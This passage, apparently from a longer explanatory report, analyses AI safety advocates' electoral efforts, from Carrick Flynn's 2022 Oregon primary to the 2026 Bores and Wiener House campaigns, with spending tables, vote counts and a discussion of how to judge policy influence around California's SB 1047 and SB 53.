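Candidates also need positions on subjects other than AI, since House members vote on all of them. Jason Poulos, the researcher who ran in Massachusetts, connected AI to Medicare for All, a universal basic income, taxes on automation and stronger unions. He also had to answer questions about Iran, Israel and the Pentagon's budget. *AI Researcher Jason Poulos Challenges Jake Auchincloss in MA-4*, an article in Boston College's student newspaper, The Heights, originally included his claim that his opponent had voted for every expansion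 of military funding, but the newspaper removed the claim because it was false.

Finally, the candidate has to find months of free time. The Hatch Act requires government scientists to resign before they run. Employees of a 501(c)(3) may run as private citizens but can't use their employer's resources. Federal rules let candidates pay themselves from campaign money, up to half of a House member's $174,000 salary or their own recent average income, whichever is lower. Few newcomers raise enough to do this. Poulos's campaign relied on volunteers, so a researcher in his position would need savings, a partner's income or a flexible employer.

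### Carrick Flynn in Oregon's 6th district

Flynn grew up in the area that became Oregon's 6th district, then worked in countries including Kenya, Liberia and India. He co-founded GovAI, a research group on AI governance, and wrote about superintelligent AI with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He moved back to Oregon in 2020. In 2022 he entered the Democratic primary for the district, which was new and had no incumbent.

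Flynn campaigned mainly on preventing pandemics, not on AI. The Biden administration had proposed a $65 billion pandemic plan that Congress had barely funded, and his supporters hoped he would make the plan his priority. Effective altruists began donating to his campaign in February, and many gave the legal maximum of $5,800.

Then Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and an effective altruist, put far more money into the race through his super PAC, Protect Our Future. In April House Majority PAC, which was close to Nancy Pelosi, announced it would spend $1 million on Flynn. Nearly all the other candidates objected and held a joint press conference. Nine days after House Majority PAC first spent money, Bold PAC, which supports Hispanic Democrats, began spending on Andrea Salinas, a state legislator. Protect Our Future started attacking her in May.

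Published totals for the money supporting Flynn range from $11 million to more than $14 million. The table combines the filings described by Carol Greenough, a Democratic organiser in the district, with figures from Stein-Perlman's *Choosing causes re Flynn for Oregon* (2022) and the comments on it.

| Source of the spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Flynn's own campaign, including an estimated $900,000 from individual effective altruists | Just under $1 million raised by the end of April |
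| Protect Our Future, supporting Flynn | More than $10 million |
| Protect Our Future, opposing Salinas | Almost $1 million |
| Justice Unites Us, a PAC that paid canvassers for Flynn | Almost $850,000 |
| House Majority PAC | $1 million |

The $11 million figure covers only Protect Our Future's spending. Stapilus (2022), in *Oregon primary election results provide a lesson in party politics*, gives $12.2 million, which seems to include House Majority PAC's spending but not the canvassers. Totals of around $14 million include the canvassers and Flynn's own campaign.

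Bankman-Fried's share was larger than it looked before the election. Justice Unites Us presented itself as an organisation led by Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, but all its money came from Protect Our Future. Bankman-Fried had also given House Majority PAC $6 million shortly before the PAC spent $1 million on Flynn. Greenough writes that Protect Our Future timed its gifts to other PACs so that voters couldn't see them until after the election.

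Salinas won with about 38% of the vote. Flynn came second of nine candidates with about 19%. He had roughly 10,400 votes in the early count, so each vote had cost about $1,350. Salinas had twice as many votes and about $2 million in backing, or a little under $100 a vote. Later ballots lowered both costs per vote but hardly changed the ratio between them.

These averages don't show how many votes another dollar would have won either candidate. As Stein-Perlman pointed out, Salinas's low cost per vote doesn't prove that her advertising worked better, because many people would have voted for her without seeing any of it. He thought Flynn would have lost even with $100 million.

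### What people learned from Flynn's defeat

Greenough, whose local group had hosted a candidates' forum with Flynn, thought he remained "an enigma to the voters". People might see three of his advertisements in an hour of television and still not know what he had done. He said on his website that he had directed a billion dollars to health programmes, and voters asked her how and with whom. He promised to defend reproductive rights but didn't explain how. Salinas had worked on health care and other issues in the state legislature and could talk about what she had achieved.

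Flynn's campaign filings listed fewer than ten Oregon donors outside his family, while Salinas's listed more than 750. About 450 of Flynn's contributions came from other states. These figures were public before the primary and would have been a better warning than prediction markets, which gave the two candidates about even odds. Some supporters took those odds to mean the race would be close, but the odds may only have reflected uncertainty about who was ahead.

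A poll on 5 May had Salinas at 18% and Flynn at 14%. Over the next two weeks she gained about 20 points and he gained five, even though his side spent several times as much. If the poll was accurate, this suggests most voters who were still undecided after months of Flynn's advertising did not want him.

Daniel Eth (2022), in *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid*, agrees that weak local ties hurt Flynn. Opponents called him an outsider although he had grown up nearby, while rivals who came from elsewhere but had lived in Oregon for longer did not face this criticism. Opponents also found that he had voted in only two of the previous 30 elections. Eth advises anyone who might run to build ties to a district early, hold a local office first and vote in every election.

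Eth was nevertheless encouraged, because he thought future candidates could avoid most of Flynn's disadvantages and would share any large advantages he had. He guessed that more than 30% of American effective altruists would have at least a one in five chance of reaching Congress if they committed themselves to a community and learned to campaign. This is much too optimistic. Flynn had a large advantage that few other candidates can expect, more than $12 million in outside support, and he still got half as many votes as Salinas.

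Bankman-Fried's support was also a problem for Flynn. Opponents and a local news outlet portrayed Flynn as a tool of the crypto industry, though Eth thought he had little interest in crypto. A reader who had grown up in the district said that because Flynn hadn't defined himself, his backers' money defined him. Eth noted that opponents had made the same charge against other candidates whom Bankman-Fried supported, with little success, and suggested that the candidates' political experience had protected them. But those candidates had also received much less, about $1 million or $2 million each, so it is unclear whether their experience or the smaller sums protected them.

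Yglesias, commenting on Eth's post, attributed part of the defeat to Flynn's bad luck in facing an opponent who could attract outside money of her own. Salinas was Bold PAC's only good chance of adding a Hispanic Democrat to the House that year. Another commenter replied that Bold PAC had started spending only after House Majority PAC intervened, which suggests that Flynn's outside money helped attract hers. Either way, Bold PAC's $1 million to $1.5 million is unlikely to explain a two-to-one margin.

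Protect Our Future's attacks also embarrassed many of Flynn's supporters. One advertisement called Salinas a "Drug Company Lobbyist", but a reader who checked its sources found that the one cited alongside that label described her lobbying for unions and other left-leaning groups. The reader did find that Express Scripts, which manages prescription drug benefits, was one of her 11 clients in 2014 and later gave her campaign $250. Flynn could not legally have edited the advertisement, but he could have condemned it.

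Eth also concluded that bad press about a candidate need not damage effective altruism. That looked reasonable in May 2022, before FTX collapsed in November and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. When a candidate relies on one donor, what people later learn about that donor also affects the candidate's reputation.

Some effective altruists blamed their own decision-making. Stein-Perlman thought donating to Flynn had been reasonable, but he disliked that people had rushed to donate with little discussion of whether the money could change the result. He also disliked that readers had voted down sceptical comments. One donor he quoted, who had given before Protect Our Future joined the race, said they might have decided differently had they known a super PAC would spend millions. Others answered that a campaign needs its own money for staff and ballot access, which a super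 PAC can't provide.

Another donor looked back four years later in *Coming around to political donations* (2026). The donor's main lesson was to check early whether voters are responding to a candidate, and to treat having already won a local office as a very good sign.

Flynn gave Salinas $2,900 for the general election, which she won. Greenough asked her about pandemics, which the people who had spent about $1 million attacking her could have done before the primary. Salinas said she would welcome advice on legislation from Flynn or other experts.

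### Whether the community should seek office at all

In July 2022 a critic within effective altruism used Flynn's defeat to argue that the movement should influence politicians already in office instead of electing its own. The critic objected to the movement recruiting and funding many candidates from its own ranks, but not to individuals running for office or working on campaigns.

The critic first argues that a new representative can do little. Of the 101 new members in the previous Congress, only 14 were the main sponsor of a bill that passed. Flynn's supporters hoped he could get the pandemic plan through, but Democrats already held the House and hadn't passed it. One more representative could also do nothing about a Senate filibuster. Republicans then won the House, so Flynn would have spent his first two years in the minority. This is a strong answer to promises about one plan, but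 it is less relevant to what he might have done over a whole career. Counting sponsored bills also misses amendments and provisions that end up in larger bills, as the critic partly acknowledged.

The critic also argued that voters care about issues other than AI, so a candidate from the movement would spend most of the campaign on those issues and make enemies over them. In a Pew survey, at most 1% named advances in technology as the country's most important problem. Public concern about AI has grown since then, but Poulos and Morris still had to take positions on health care, policing and abortion, and each position could lose them supporters who agreed with them about AI.

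Partisanship is a more serious problem, and this part of the argument has held up best. Only about 3% of effective altruists called themselves right-wing, and nearly all effective altruists lived in places where only a Democrat could win. If they ran many candidates, the movement would become a faction of the Democratic Party, and Republicans would have less reason to listen to it or join it. The researchers and technologists described here who ran in 2026 were all Democrats, though supporters can answer that they would back Republicans too.

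Another worry was that elections would give opponents a reason to attack a movement that had no organised enemies. Eth had pointed out that Flynn's rivals ignored his work on superintelligence, his veganism and his ties to effective altruism. The critic thought crypto had been an easier target. By 2025 the movement had well-funded opponents anyway. Leading the Future started before Bores or Wiener announced their campaigns, and it mainly objected to state legislation. Staying out of elections would probably not have prevented this opposition unless advocates had also stayed out of legislatures.

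The remaining claim is that lobbying would achieve more. The movement had money and plenty of researchers and writers, and $14 million would have paid a dedicated lobbying team for years. Greenough had worked in both lobbying and elections and valued both. She thought lobbying worked best with legislators who already shared the lobbyist's goals, and with committee chairs, who control the agenda. But she had moved into elections because electing well-informed people was sometimes the quickest way to change a policy. Her experience supports helping sympathetic politicians win, whether or not they are researchers.

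### The researchers who ran in 2026

Poulos came closer than Flynn to running on AI. He has a doctorate in political science from the University of California, Berkeley, worked on AI and health policy at Harvard Medical School, and designs tests for the most advanced AI systems. According to Fall River Reporter's *Jason Poulos to try and unseat U.S. Congressman Jake Auchincloss*, he grew up in Massachusetts and went to a public high school in the district. His campaign was mostly about AI taking people's jobs and concentrating wealth. He said little about losing control of AI, so whether he counts as an AI safety candidate depends on how broadly one uses the term.

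Morris, who had worked with AI for 15 years, similarly argued in Karl for Congress' *Congress Will Not Regulate AI Without New Leadership* (2025) that it was time to "put an expert in the room". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Temple professor is going after ‘Big Tech’* (2025) lists data privacy and job losses among his main issues.

| | Jason Poulos | Karl Morris |
|---|---|---|
| Seat | Massachusetts, 4th District | Pennsylvania, 3rd District |
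| Party | Democrat | Democrat |
| Main opposition | Incumbent Jake Auchincloss | Open seat with about a dozen entrants |
| Signatures | More than 2,000; qualified | 1,406 filed, fewer than 1,000 valid; removed |
| Money raised | $68,407 by 12 August, about $5,000 of it his own | $53,492, of which $33,718 was his own |
| Result | Lost the primary, 27% to 73% | Not on the ballot |

Poulos's total comes from the *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) filed by his campaign, Poulos for Massachusetts. Early in the year he had raised about $9,100, while Auchincloss had nearly $7 million in the bank, according to The Heights' *Auchincloss Amasses $7 Million War Chest, Trounces Primary Challengers in Fundraising*. The progressive group Our Revolution Massachusetts endorsed Poulos, according to Political Revolution. He refused money from corporate, crypto and AI PACs.

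Poulos received 24,524 votes, according to the Massachusetts Secretary of the Commonwealth's *2026 U.S. House Democratic Primary* (2026). That is about twice Flynn's early count, even though Poulos had almost no money, raising less than $3 per vote. The comparison makes him look stronger than he was, because he was the incumbent's only challenger and voters unhappy with Auchincloss had nobody else on the ballot to choose. Ellis Insight (2026), a political analysis site, wrote that Auchincloss "easily dispatched" him. Poulos's best result was 40% in Sherborn, the small town where he lives.

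Cole Carter, a software engineer who wanted protections for workers against AI, ran for the same Philadelphia seat as Morris and also failed to reach the ballot, so neither man's ideas were tested in an election. Morris fell a few hundred valid signatures short.

### Scientists as candidates

Scientists and doctors sometimes win without having held office. Bill Foster, a physicist, won a House seat in Illinois in 2008, and Kim Schrier, a paediatrician, won one in Washington State in 2018. These wins don't show how often such candidates succeed, because people remember them and forget the many scientists who lose primaries.

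314 Action, a group that supports Democrats with scientific backgrounds, backed Stanford in Philadelphia. She had practised medicine for more than 20 years and became well known in 2020 for founding a group that brought COVID-19 tests and vaccines to Black neighbourhoods. Biden then made her a regional health director. By May she was one of the three leading candidates. Dave Oxman, another physician, entered the race with help from a PAC for scientifically trained Democrats but dropped out in March and endorsed her.

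Stanford had no more experience of elected office than Morris, but many voters had seen her work or been vaccinated because of it. An AI safety researcher's best work may be a paper that few people in the district will read. Researchers who hope to run could first spend a few years on something local, such as helping schools or a city council decide how to use AI. Experience as an organiser can also take the place of experience in office. Maxwell Frost, an activist whom Protect Our Future supported after Flynn's defeat, won a House seat in Florida in 2022 without having held office.

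### When donors are likely to help

A commenter on LessWrong wrote that AI safety donors will probably support a candidate who is good on AI safety, is visibly qualified for the job, and has a realistic chance of winning. The office also has to be important, or offer a credible path to an important government role by about 2033.

| Condition | Flynn in 2022 | Poulos in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good on AI safety | Yes, though he campaigned on pandemics | Partly; he tests advanced AI but campaigned on jobs |
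| Visibly qualified | To donors, yes; to many local voters, no | Strong research record, no political one |
| Winnable race | A long shot in an open seat; one supporter guessed 30% | Very unlikely against a well-funded incumbent |
| Important office | Yes | Yes |

Flynn's donors focused most on the first and last conditions. He fell short on the second and third, which are harder to judge from another state. Poulos's race would not have met the third condition on the day he entered it.

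The commenter thinks few people meet all four conditions. Researchers who suddenly run for Congress usually seem unqualified to voters and can't win, while a seat in a state legislature usually isn't important enough, especially for someone who first runs in 2028 or later. The commenter would rather help powerful incumbents feel safe standing up to the AI industry than recruit new candidates.

This makes Eth's advice to start locally hard to follow, because the office that would make a researcher electable may take too long to lead to higher office. But the commenter probably undervalues state legislatures, which passed California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Someone elected to a state legislature in 2028 could work on such bills immediately and still run for Congress in 2030 or 2032.

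The next prominent candidate from the AI safety movement may have the political record that Flynn lacked. Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First and once represented Oklahoma in the House, is likely to run for president, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Leading AI Safety Advocate Likely to Run for President* (2026). It is much less certain that he could win the nomination.

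## Backing legislators with a record on AI: the Bores and Wiener campaigns

Donors who want a member of Congress with both political experience and an interest in AI can support a state legislator who has already passed an AI law, rather than wait for a researcher to gain political experience. Such a candidate has won elections and knows how to get a bill through a legislature. Donors can also learn more from reading the bill and seeing how much the candidate gave up to pass it than they would from a campaign promise.

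Donors can use this strategy only when a legislator with the right record wants the job just as a winnable seat opens. Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, who drew the most money from AI safety donors in 2026, were both Democrats, but Republican legislators have taken similar risks. Doug Fiefia of Utah kept campaigning on AI safety after the White House pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, and in June he won election to the state Senate, Axios reported.

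### Two candidates with similar records

| | Alex Bores | Scott Wiener |
|---|---|---|
| Previous office | New York State Assembly, from Manhattan's East Side | California State Senate, from San Francisco |
| AI safety law | RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 | SB 53, signed in September 2025, after the governor vetoed his broader SB 1047 in 2024 |
| Best known for | AI regulation | Making it easier to build housing |
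| House district | Midtown and the Upper East and Upper West Sides | San Francisco |
| Retiring member | Jerry Nadler, who endorsed Micah Lasher | Nancy Pelosi, who endorsed Connie Chan |
| Deciding contest | Democratic primary in June, with eight candidates | General election in November, between two Democrats |
| Result | Lost, 35.0% to 39.1% | Won |

AI safety donors saw Bores and Wiener as close substitutes. Eric Neyman, the analyst who had estimated in October 2025 what a donation to Bores would achieve, ranked Bores first and Wiener second. But Wiener started from a much stronger local position. He was one of the best-known politicians in his city, while Bores was one of several ambitious Democrats in Manhattan and was less well connected than Lasher.

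Lasher had worked for Nadler and former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and had been Governor Kathy Hochul's policy director. He won the 2024 Democratic primary for his Assembly seat with 53% of the vote and Nadler's support, according to West Side Rag's *Micah Lasher Wins UWS/Morningside Heights State Assembly Democratic Primary*. Hochul and Bloomberg both endorsed him for Congress.

Bores raised $2.2 million in 2025, but only 16% of it came from Manhattan, compared with 68% of Lasher's money (City & State, 2026). Reliance on outside money had also been a warning sign in Carrick Flynn's filings in Oregon. It was a much weaker sign for Bores, because he still raised about $350,000 in Manhattan and already represented part of the district.

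### The New York race up to April

When Bores announced his campaign on 20 October 2025, Neyman expected him to say little about AI, because few voters cared about it. That changed in November, when the industry's super PAC network, Leading the Future, declared Bores its first target.

The network spent $1 million on an advertisement that attacked Bores's former job at Palantir, a data analytics company, instead of his AI law. In it, the network called him a hypocrite for now wanting limits on AI. It presumably thought Manhattan Democrats would dislike Palantir more than AI regulation. Bores has said he left because of Palantir's work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal deportation agency. Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* notes that one of Palantir's founders, Joe Lonsdale, had contributed to Leading the Future.

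Bores responded by talking about AI constantly. Early in 2026 he published a plan that called for independent safety tests of powerful models, mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents and a tax on large AI companies to pay for an "AI dividend". It also covered children's use of chatbots, data privacy and electricity bills near data centres, which could matter to voters who weren't worried about catastrophe. National newspapers and podcasts covered him as the man AI billionaires were trying to stop, and he got far more attention than a first-time House candidate usually does.

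Erik Bottcher dropped out in December to run for the state Senate. The remaining candidates included two celebrities, John F. Kennedy's grandson Jack Schlossberg and George Conway, a lawyer known for attacking Donald Trump. A March poll put Bores at 20%, Lasher at 19%, Schlossberg at 18% and Conway at 13%, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. The poll suggests that nobody was far ahead, though it may have overstated Bores's support because it was supplied by Public First Action, which was spending money to elect him.

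In his April post *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, Neyman raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning from 20% to 30%, with Lasher at 55% and Schlossberg at 15%. Prediction markets gave Bores about the same chance but put Schlossberg higher. Neyman thought the attacks had helped Bores by getting him favourable coverage.

Neyman thought Leading the Future mainly wanted to make an example of Bores, so he did not conclude that the network had made a mistake. He reasoned that Bores, as the underdog, would probably lose anyway, and that the network could then take credit and frighten other legislators. People who worked on AI policy in Washington told him this was already working, and that advisers were telling members of Congress to avoid the subject.

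Neyman thought this made a Bores victory more valuable, because it would make the network look weak. He also expected House Democrats to treat Bores as their expert on AI from his first term, and thought Bores's new fame improved his chances of winning higher office.

Neyman now estimated that a $3,500 donation would gain Bores about five votes, down from 12 in his October estimate, because outside groups were spending much more than he had expected. He estimated that it would raise Bores's chance of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points, about a quarter of his estimate for a donation on the first day. He still recommended donating, and wouldn't have been surprised if fewer than a thousand votes decided the race.

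### What each side spent

Press reports give very different spending totals for the primary. On election night, NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* put Public First's spending for Bores at about $13 million. Other outlets reported $18 million or $19 million, which included spending by other groups. Estimates of what the industry spent against him range from $6 million to Bores's own figure of "over $10 million".

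Federal filings resolve most of this. The table shows the running totals for the two main networks. The June and final figures cover only Think Big and the Jobs and Democracy PAC, the networks' super PACs for Democratic races.

| Date | Leading the Future, against Bores | Public First, for Bores |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $1.95 million | $0.60 million |
| Early June | $4.17 million | $3.01 million |
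| 10 June | $6.47 million | $3.90 million |
| Final total | $8.16 million | $15.03 million |

The 10 June figures come from Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed with the FEC, and the equivalent report from Jobs and Democracy. The final totals come from Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) and its page on Jobs and Democracy, which both draw on FEC filings. The $6 million figure was therefore roughly right two weeks before the vote, but the filings don't support Bores's figure of $10 million.

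Smaller groups also supported Bores. By early June, Transformer had counted $1.90 million from the super PAC You Can Push Back and $581,549 from Dream NYC. Guardrails Alliance added $285,000 in the last week, according to Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch*. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, Rogelberg (2026) put the total for all groups on Bores's side at $19 million, which implies about $4 million from the smaller ones.

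Besides the AI groups, Bloomberg put $10 million into a super PAC for Lasher, his former aide. Campbell and Wuthmann (2026), in *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat*, counted more than $39 million in outside spending altogether. About $19 million of it supported Bores, and about $18 million opposed him or supported Lasher.

### Why Bores lost

Lasher won on 23 June by about four points. Schlossberg finished far behind with 11%, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026). The article listed OpenAI among the night's winners because the company's president had helped pay for the attacks.

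The attacks could have caused Bores's defeat. He lost by about 5,000 votes, so Think Big's $8.16 million would have had to move one vote for every $1,600 spent, which isn't implausible. But Public First's network spent nearly twice as much to help him, and anyone who thinks the attacks decided the race has to explain why that spending didn't offset them.

Timing is a possible explanation. Think Big had spent nearly four fifths of its money by 10 June, while Jobs and Democracy had spent about a quarter. Voters saw months of attacks before most of the supportive advertising arrived, and by then there were so many ads that one more probably made little difference. Public First might have achieved more by spending the same money in March. Even so, Bloomberg spent more to help Lasher than the AI industry spent to hurt Bores, and he would probably have done so even if Bores had never mentioned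 AI.

Nathan Calvin of Encode argues that the industry's attacks helped Bores. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash lifted him "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Neyman had made a similar argument in April, before anyone knew the result.

Bores clearly rose in the polls, but it's hard to say how much of this was backlash. Early polls of a crowded primary mostly measure name recognition, and a candidate with $2.2 million and a seat in the Assembly would have become better known even without the attacks. Calvin also works for a group that campaigned for the RAISE Act, so he has a reason to want other legislators to believe that industry attacks backfire. He may still be right, but mainly because the attacks attracted money to Bores's side. Public First probably wouldn't have spent $15 million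 on a primary that the industry had ignored.

The best-supported explanation is that Lasher was already the favourite. In October 2025, before the attacks began, Neyman guessed that Lasher would get about 35% of the vote and Bores 25%. Lasher beat that guess by four points and Bores by ten. Neyman had given Bottcher 15%, and some of both gains must have come from that share. City & State attributed the result partly to geography, since the challenger came from the East Side and the West Side wanted to keep the seat Nadler had held for decades.

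So Lasher's local standing probably decided who won, while the fight over AI made the race closer. The attacks may have lost Bores some votes, but the result hardly supports the claim that a super PAC can defeat whoever it likes.

Bores presented the result as a failure for his opponents. In a statement quoted by WYSU, he said they had "set out to make people afraid to stand up to them" and had instead learned how ready people were to push back. He told supporters that he hadn't entered the race "to make a point about AI", and that his opponents had chosen to make an example of him. A month later he discussed what voters had told him about AI, and how the money had changed the race, on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare (Frazier, Bores and Rozenshtein, 2026).

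### What Lasher's victory changed

Leading the Future did not keep a supporter of AI regulation out of the seat. Lasher, who won, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either. According to Rogelberg, he promised to pursue the same agenda on AI regulation as Bores.

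Lasher and Bores would therefore probably have voted the same way on an AI bill in the House, but Bores would probably have worked harder to get one to a vote. He has a master's degree in computer science, built much of his campaign around AI and owed his national reputation to the issue. Lasher campaigned on housing, the cost of living and opposing Trump. Members of Congress have to choose a few subjects to spend their time on, and Bores was much more likely to choose AI.

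Neyman's estimate of the seat's value compared Bores with an ordinary member of Congress. Donors should have compared him with the person most likely to beat him, who had co-sponsored the law Bores wrote. The benefit of electing Bores would then have looked smaller, though donors could still have decided he was worth the money, because writing a law isn't the same as co-sponsoring it. Future donors can check whether rivals have similar records in a few minutes by looking up their votes.

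The effect on other legislators may matter more than either man's work in the House. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group and used to work for Google, told Rogelberg that super PACs on both sides were partly "sending a signal to other politicians". In New York, the industry left Lasher alone although he had co-sponsored the bill, so a cautious legislator might conclude that it's safe to vote for AI regulation but dangerous to lead on it. Because bills need someone to lead them, that conclusion would help the industry nearly as much as open opposition to regulation would.

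It isn't clear that legislators drew this lesson. Neyman predicted that Leading the Future would take credit for the loss, and election night was the time to do it. Instead, its co-founder Josh Vlasto told Axios that the network would keep backing candidates who want a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took this as an admission that the network hadn't caused the loss. Vlasto may equally have chosen those words because voters disliked the AI industry that year.

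A commenter on Neyman's update pointed out that the strategy only works if politicians misjudge how much the money matters, and suggested getting well-known political writers to correct them. Neyman agreed that politicians would infer too much from a single close race, but added that attack ads are unpleasant for their targets whether or not the ads lose them votes.

### Wiener's race in San Francisco

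Wiener had a much easier path. After Pelosi announced her retirement in November 2025, he was the best-funded candidate for an open seat in a city he already represented. He and Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, finished in the top two in June and faced each other again that November.

On AI, the candidates mostly argued over who would regulate it better. Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI*, reported that canvassers were having to learn how to answer voters' questions about AI. The two candidates clashed in a debate at the start of October over who would regulate it more aggressively and who was closer to organised labour, according to Miller (2026), in *Two progressives, one congressional seat*. As in New York, no leading candidate favoured leaving AI companies alone.

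In mid-October Public First Action reportedly put another $3 million behind Wiener. *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (Zhou, 2026) describes the money as a gift, and some later coverage says his campaign "received" it. But a nonprofit may not give a House candidate $3 million, so the group must have spent it independently of him. The money didn't go through the super PAC Jobs and Democracy, whose list of supported candidates doesn't include Wiener, so that PAC's filings wouldn't show it.

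Wiener's opponents criticised the spending because Anthropic is one of the group's main funders. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review, Wiener answered that the group backed him because he was the first American legislator to propose AI rules and get them passed. That claim is a little too broad, since states had already passed other kinds of AI rules. Pho's later article more carefully credits him with the first major state AI safety law.

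His answer explains why the group liked him, but critics were asking whether he would now do what Anthropic wants. In his favor, he introduced SB 1047 in 2024, before Public First existed, and Anthropic gave only tentative support to an amended version. The group also couldn't spend Anthropic's gift on federal elections. None of this rules out future influence. A better test is whether he supports rules that would hurt Anthropic, and his proposals since the election suggest that he does.

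Lopez (2026) reported in *Connie Chan concedes in congressional race to replace Pelosi* that Chan conceded the day after the election, saying she no longer saw a path to victory. Wiener led by large margins in the parts of the city with the most voters, according to Waldron's *Maps* (2026).

Zhou and Gilman (2026), in *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*, found at least $18 million in spending behind Wiener and $5 million behind Chan. Without Public First's $3 million, Wiener's side would still have outspent Chan's by about three to one. The group's money probably wasn't necessary, and it gave his opponents something to criticise. Its donors might have achieved more with the money in a closer race, though in October they couldn't rule out that Pelosi's endorsement would make this one close.

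### What Wiener wants from Congress

Wiener takes office in January 2027 with a long list of requests. Soon after his victory he said he would seek a place on a select committee on AI if Democrats form one. He wants a strong federal regulator, along the lines of a bill from Representative Ro Khanna, a fellow California Democrat. He also supports:

- testing and audits of AI systems
- protection for whistleblowers
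- a requirement that AI systems have a kill switch
- leaving states free to pass their own AI laws

By December, Wiener was asking for more, saying at an event in San Francisco that Congress should take "very strong action" within its first 100 days (Lotz, 2026, *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*). He wants to block recursive self-improvement, in which AI contributes substantially to developing better AI, until strong safeguards exist, and possibly permanently. He also wants to cap the computing power that companies use for research, development and training, and direct more of it to consumer products and safety research.

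These rules would bind Anthropic at least as tightly as its competitors. A November report from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had alarmed Wiener, who called it "very concerning". Many readers took the report as evidence that Anthropic had already achieved recursive self-improvement. Trying to stop Anthropic's research would be an unlikely first step for a legislator who was merely repaying the company for its support.

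Wiener may find it hard to get any of this passed. Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick*, notes that he joins a Democratic majority that seems ready to regulate AI comprehensively, but as a freshman. He won't chair a committee or decide which bills reach the floor. A select committee would give him a platform, but such committees usually hold hearings and publish reports, and they can't send bills to the floor. Any law would also have to get past the Senate and the president.

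Wiener can still supply bill text and expertise to a senior member such as Khanna, write amendments to bills that are already moving, and tell colleagues which of the industry's objections he heard in California and what happened after the law passed. He also has experience recovering from defeat. After the governor vetoed SB 1047, he came back the next year with a narrower bill and got it signed. Donors probably won't get the compute cap that some expected in 2027, but they do have a well-informed advocate in the majority.

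### What two races can show

The results in New York and San Francisco are consistent with almost any theory of how money affects elections. Wiener won with more than three times as much money on his side as on his opponent's, while Bores narrowly lost with about equal money on each side, counting Bloomberg's. But Wiener was also the more experienced candidate, and Lasher had the stronger local network, so both races could have ended the same way even if money made no difference. Endorsements from retiring members don't help settle the question either, since Nadler's choice won and Pelosi's lost.

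The effect of volunteers is even harder to judge from the results, because nobody can identify the votes they won. In April, Neyman guessed that phone banking and canvassing would gain one vote for every five to ten hours of work. At that rate, closing a gap of 5,000 votes would have taken 25,000 to 50,000 hours. He thought people might gain a vote an hour by talking to voters they already knew, which would have cut the total to 5,000 hours, or 50 hours each from 100 people. But few researchers know 50 undecided Democrats in Manhattan, so a community that wants to use this method has to make friends in a district years before it needs their votes.

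The two elections also couldn't measure how much voters care about AI, although NOTUS described Bores's race as a likely indicator of where Democratic voters stood on the issue. Bores's main rival, Lasher, agreed with him about AI, so a voter who wanted strict AI laws could choose Lasher for his work on housing. In a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, which Rogelberg cites, AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39.

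The races show that a candidate can make AI regulation a central promise, attract $8 million in attacks for it and still come within about four points of winning. Both districts were rich, heavily Democratic parts of large cities, so this is mainly useful to legislators in similar places. A Republican in Utah or a Democrat in a swing district would learn more from Fiefia's campaign, or from a race in which the leading candidates disagree about whether to regulate AI.

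## Whether the engagement has changed policy

Scott Wiener and the other newcomers who won in November 2026 take their seats in January 2027, so none has yet voted in Congress. Any effect the AI safety community has had on policy so far came from its work on bills and meetings with politicians, or from what sitting politicians expected donors and voters to do.

### How to judge a claim of influence

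Advocates use the word "influence" for several quite different results:

- **Access:** a legislator or staffer agrees to meet them.
- **A stated position:** a politician publicly supports what they want.
- **A vote:** a legislator votes for it.
- **An enacted law:** someone has to do something they would not otherwise have done.

Gaining access to legislators or winning their public support doesn't necessarily change policy. The donors in Kalla and Broockman's experiment got meetings with more senior staff, but it is unknown whether the meetings changed any votes. Likewise, more than 100 British legislators have signed ControlAI's statement, but Britain still has no law banning superintelligence.

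Knowing who did what before a decision, and what else could explain the outcome, helps show whether the engagement changed it. Checking dates settles many cases, since a donation made after a vote can't have caused it. After that, the best evidence is specific, such as a clause that an advocate drafted or a legislator who switched sides and explained why. Advocates' own accounts are weaker evidence because advocates use their victories to raise money.

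### SB 1047 and SB 53 in California

AI safety advocates worked on SB 1047 from the beginning. Wiener got the idea partly from salons in San Francisco where researchers and activists discussed AI, according to a New York Times report quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*. The Center for AI Safety and Encode co-sponsored the bill and shaped much of it, along with Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit that wanted the state to build a computing cluster for academics.

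California's SB 1047 passed in August 2024 by 49 votes to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate, according to Astral Codex Ten. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nancy Pelosi opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

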